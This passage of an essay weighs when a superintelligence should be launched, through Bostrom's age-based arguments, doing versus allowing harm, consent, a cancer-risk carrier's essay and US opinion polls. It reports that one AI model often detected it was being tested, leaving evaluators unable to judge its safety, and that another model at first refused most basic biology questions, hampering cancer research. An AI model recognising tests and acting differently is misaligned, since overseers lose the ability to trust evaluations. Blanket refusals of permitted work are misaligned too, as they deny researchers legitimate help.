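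Suppose a society has ten 20-year-olds for every 80-year-old, and AI would stop ageing. If everyone's interests count equally, a year of delay has to remove about 0.5 points of risk to be worthwhile. If each 80-year-old's interests count double, it has to remove about 0.9 points.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years of life left, on average, than people in rich countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which might suggest that the poor would prefer waiting, but he replies that this only narrows the gap in remaining years.

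His argument assumes that the worse off would get the treatments. A catastrophe would kill poor people along with everyone else, but a cure might reach them decades late, as the treatment for tuberculosis has. If so, an early launch would expose them to the full risk and give them only part of the benefit. Giving priority to the worse off would then be a reason to arrange access before launching, and possibly to wait.

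Age complicates the argument further, because it is not obvious whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes a person worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier |
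| Dying before about 70 | The young | Considerably later |

He rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic disease at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give it to the 10-year-old just because they are younger now, since both would otherwise live equally long.

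A similar case counts against giving priority to people with few years left. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old will both die tomorrow, and one dose would give either of them ten more years. They have equally little time left, but most people would give the dose to the 20-year-old.

Total length of life gives plausible answers in both cases, but it is much less clear that this measure favours an early launch. On the death rates assumed here, an 80-year-old today will live to about 90 on average and a 20-year-old to about 80, because some people die before they get old, so the young are worse off by this measure. Bostrom gets the opposite result for rich countries by assuming that life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, so that today's young people gain from decades of medical progress. They would have to gain more than ten years to live longer than today's 80-year-olds. That is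 possible, but Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990. For poor countries, where many children die, Bostrom leaves the question open.

### The full cup

The last row of the table shows what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer than that adds little, just as pouring more water adds nothing to a full cup.

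If this view is right, the case for hurrying is much weaker. A 20-year-old can already expect to live about 47 of the 50 years between 20 and 70. Even a cure for ageing would raise that only to about 49, so the highest risk they should accept falls from 96% to about 4%. An 80-year-old has almost nothing to gain or lose. Bostrom points out that a better quality of life would still be valuable. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 20-year-old's limit would rise to about 52%.

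Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with what usually comes with it. The years after 70 often bring pain, loneliness and dependence on others, so many people understandably don't look forward to them. A treatment for ageing would remove much of this. A 90-year-old with a healthy young body and friends who were also alive and well would have as much reason as anyone to want another year.

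He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

These are good reasons to think that a year of life can be worth as much to someone of 90 as to someone of 30, but they don't show that the two have an equal claim to it. An old woman may want very much to live and still think that a child should get the last dose of a medicine. Philosophers call the idea behind this "fair innings", after the turns in cricket: everyone should get a normal lifespan before anyone gets extra. Bostrom distinguishes this from the full cup view, and notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become longer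 too. His reasons for rejecting the full cup view therefore mostly don't apply to fair innings. A supporter of fair innings could object to an early launch because it endangers children's chances of a normal lifespan to give old people a longer one.

### Is blocking a cure a harm?

In a forum exchange, Barnett said that if he got cancer and someone stopped the cure from being developed in time, that person would have harmed him. He said a government that forces AI companies to slow down is like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head.

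His critic replied that people can sue a factory for giving them cancer, but not a scientist for retiring a year before finding the cure. Barnett didn't see why it mattered who could sue, since the patient died in both cases. The critic then conceded that the patient is harmed, but blamed the disease. The critic objected that the word "harm" unfairly made regulators look responsible for the deaths, which mattered because a policy that hurts people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them. The critic suggested saying instead that regulation has a cost in lives.

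They were arguing about the philosophical distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philippa Foot illustrated it in 1984 with two rescues. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people think the rescuers may leave the one person behind but may not run someone over. Strict utilitarians disagree, because they judge actions only by their results.

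Stopping someone else's rescue is harder to classify. Jeff McMahan (1993) imagined a firefighter who puts a net under a person jumping from a burning building, then moves it to catch two others. McMahan thought that the firefighter lets the first person die, but that an enemy who took the net away would kill that person. Matthew Hanser (1999) argued that preventing people from being saved is distinct from both killing and letting die.

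An AI company that pauses its own work resembles the firefighter, because it withdraws its own help. A legal pause is closer to Barnett's gunman, because the government uses force to stop other people from helping. But the surgeon in his example endangers nobody other than the patient. If the operation had a 5% chance of blowing up the hospital, most people would want someone to stop it, even if the patient then died.

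Drug regulation is a closer comparison. Governments forbid companies to sell a new drug until trials are complete, and some patients who would have lived with the drug die during those trials. Few people call this killing, but most would agree that the regulator owes those patients a good reason. The same seems true of a legal pause on AI. It prevents people from being saved, so it needs a justification, and a large enough danger to everyone else can provide one.

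The distinction between causing harm and allowing it affects companies and governments differently. A company that launches a system might cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, it only allows people to die of disease. That is a reason for the company to be more cautious than the totals suggest. A government that permits the launch only allows a company to endanger people, but a government that forbids it uses force. Taken alone, the distinction could therefore make a government more reluctant to intervene. But governments also have a duty to protect people from dangers that others create, which is why they restrict factories that release carcinogens. Because of that duty, having only issued the permit would not excuse a government after a catastrophe.

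If causing a death is worse than allowing one, the break-even figure changes but still matters. Suppose causing a death is ten times as bad, and that a launch would cause deaths while a pause would only allow them. The ceiling for a year of delay then falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.08. A pause that reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a point would still be a mistake if medicine could prevent every death. If Barnett is right that forcing companies to pause is as bad as causing the deaths, the ceiling returns to 0.76.

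### Whose consent?

Unlike a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery, the people who launch a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, including people who have never heard of it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* objected in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided on everyone's behalf that AGI should exist. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox that power was already so concentrated that the public had no way even to propose not building it.

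One reply is that people would also die because of a pause they didn't agree to. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for an early launch, but they can't choose the launch date for themselves alone, and neither can a healthy person who would rather wait. Nobody could adopt either policy if it required everyone's consent. A rule of unanimous consent favours whichever policy counts as the default, and the two sides disagree about whether that is continuing to develop AI or not endangering people.

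This reply shows that launching and pausing both impose something on people, but the impositions differ somewhat. A launch would expose people to a danger that somebody created, whereas a patient who dies during a pause dies of a disease they already had. Nobody could compensate anyone after extinction, while governments can partly make up for a pause by paying for medical research and existing treatments, although that won't help someone whose disease has no treatment.

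People tolerate some risks that they never agreed to. An aircraft may crash into the house of someone who has never flown, but the chance is tiny, and most people benefit from air travel in some way. An AI launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more dangerous, and some of the people exposed to it might never get the resulting treatments. Sharing the benefits widely would make the risk easier to justify, but it wouldn't mean that people had consented to it.

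Even a willing public would struggle to give informed consent. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in similar operations, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and the tests on existing systems are hard to interpret. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers were testing it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez wants voters, as well as executives and policymakers, to help decide how fast AI develops.

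Voting is probably the most practical substitute for consent, but it has gaps. Children, who make up almost a third of the world's population and have the most years to lose, can't vote. Voters in the United States would in effect decide for people in countries with no AI companies. And a majority could easily outvote the dying, who are few at any one time.

Bostrom describes how this last problem could extend a delay indefinitely. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, waiting a few more decades will always suit them. By then, a younger group with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more if a single company or an international body controls the launch. A fixed end date, or seats for patients on the body that decides, would reduce the danger.

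### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes that more powerful AI will arrive late, even though she has unusually strong reasons to want a cure for cancer soon. She learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Amodei became her mentor at about that time and helped her enter the field. In June 2026, when she was 35, she wrote in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40, and her mother was diagnosed at 45.

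One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has improved fastest in games, mathematics and programming, where a system can practise endlessly and see at once whether it has succeeded. That isn't possible in cancer research, because doctors can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe the analysis they want in plain English.

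Her other reason is that institutions aren't ready. Anthropic feared that people would use its Fable 5 model to make biological weapons, so it initially blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. Pierson notes that this made it less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. A couple of days later, the American government banned foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic then shut it down. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. But she would rather wait for treatment and give society more time to deal with the effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

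Pierson's essay shows that a personal stake in faster cures doesn't settle what someone will want. But because she doubts that a cure is near, she expects to lose less by waiting than someone who believes Amodei's forecast. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* also combines a personal stake with doubt about a cure. Emilia Javorsky, who lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago, reviewed the medical literature to see how much treatment had improved since then, and she rejects the promise that superintelligence will provide the cure. A harder test of whether a personal stake settles the question would be someone who expects a cure within five years, will die in three without it, and still wants a pause.

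Barnett's surgeon example also raises an objection to Pierson. She may accept a greater risk of cancer for herself, but a pause would impose that choice on other people with her mutation, some of whom may already be ill and past the point where preventive surgery could help. The objection applies equally to a patient who wants AI developed faster, because that patient would be accepting a risk of extinction on Pierson's behalf.

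### What the polls show

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 thought it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and very few wanted to end AI development completely. Most thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

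Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, while 25% opposed it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But when pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The same voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

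These results are compatible, because someone can support a ban when the alternative seems to be doing nothing and still prefer standards when a pollster offers them. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a single question about both can't show how many people support each.

People seem to want slower AI progress even though they expect medical benefits from it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found that most Americans saw both good reasons to develop expert-level and superhuman AI and good reasons not to.

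Younger people are more negative about AI, as the survival comparison would predict. In a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But few of them have probably compared their remaining years of life with the chance of a catastrophe. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) suggests that worries about jobs may explain part of the difference, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow age.

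Answers about extinction are also hard to interpret. A third of the people in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters considered extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Those who considered extinction likely but didn't name AI may think that voting can't change the outcome or that the danger is far away, or they may not fully believe their own answer.

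None of these results shows how many years of medical progress people would give up for a given reduction in risk. A useful question would specify both the delay and the reduction, such as whether people would accept a cure for cancer five years later if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%. Pollsters would also need to ask it in other countries, since about 96% of the people who would bear the consequences live outside the United States.
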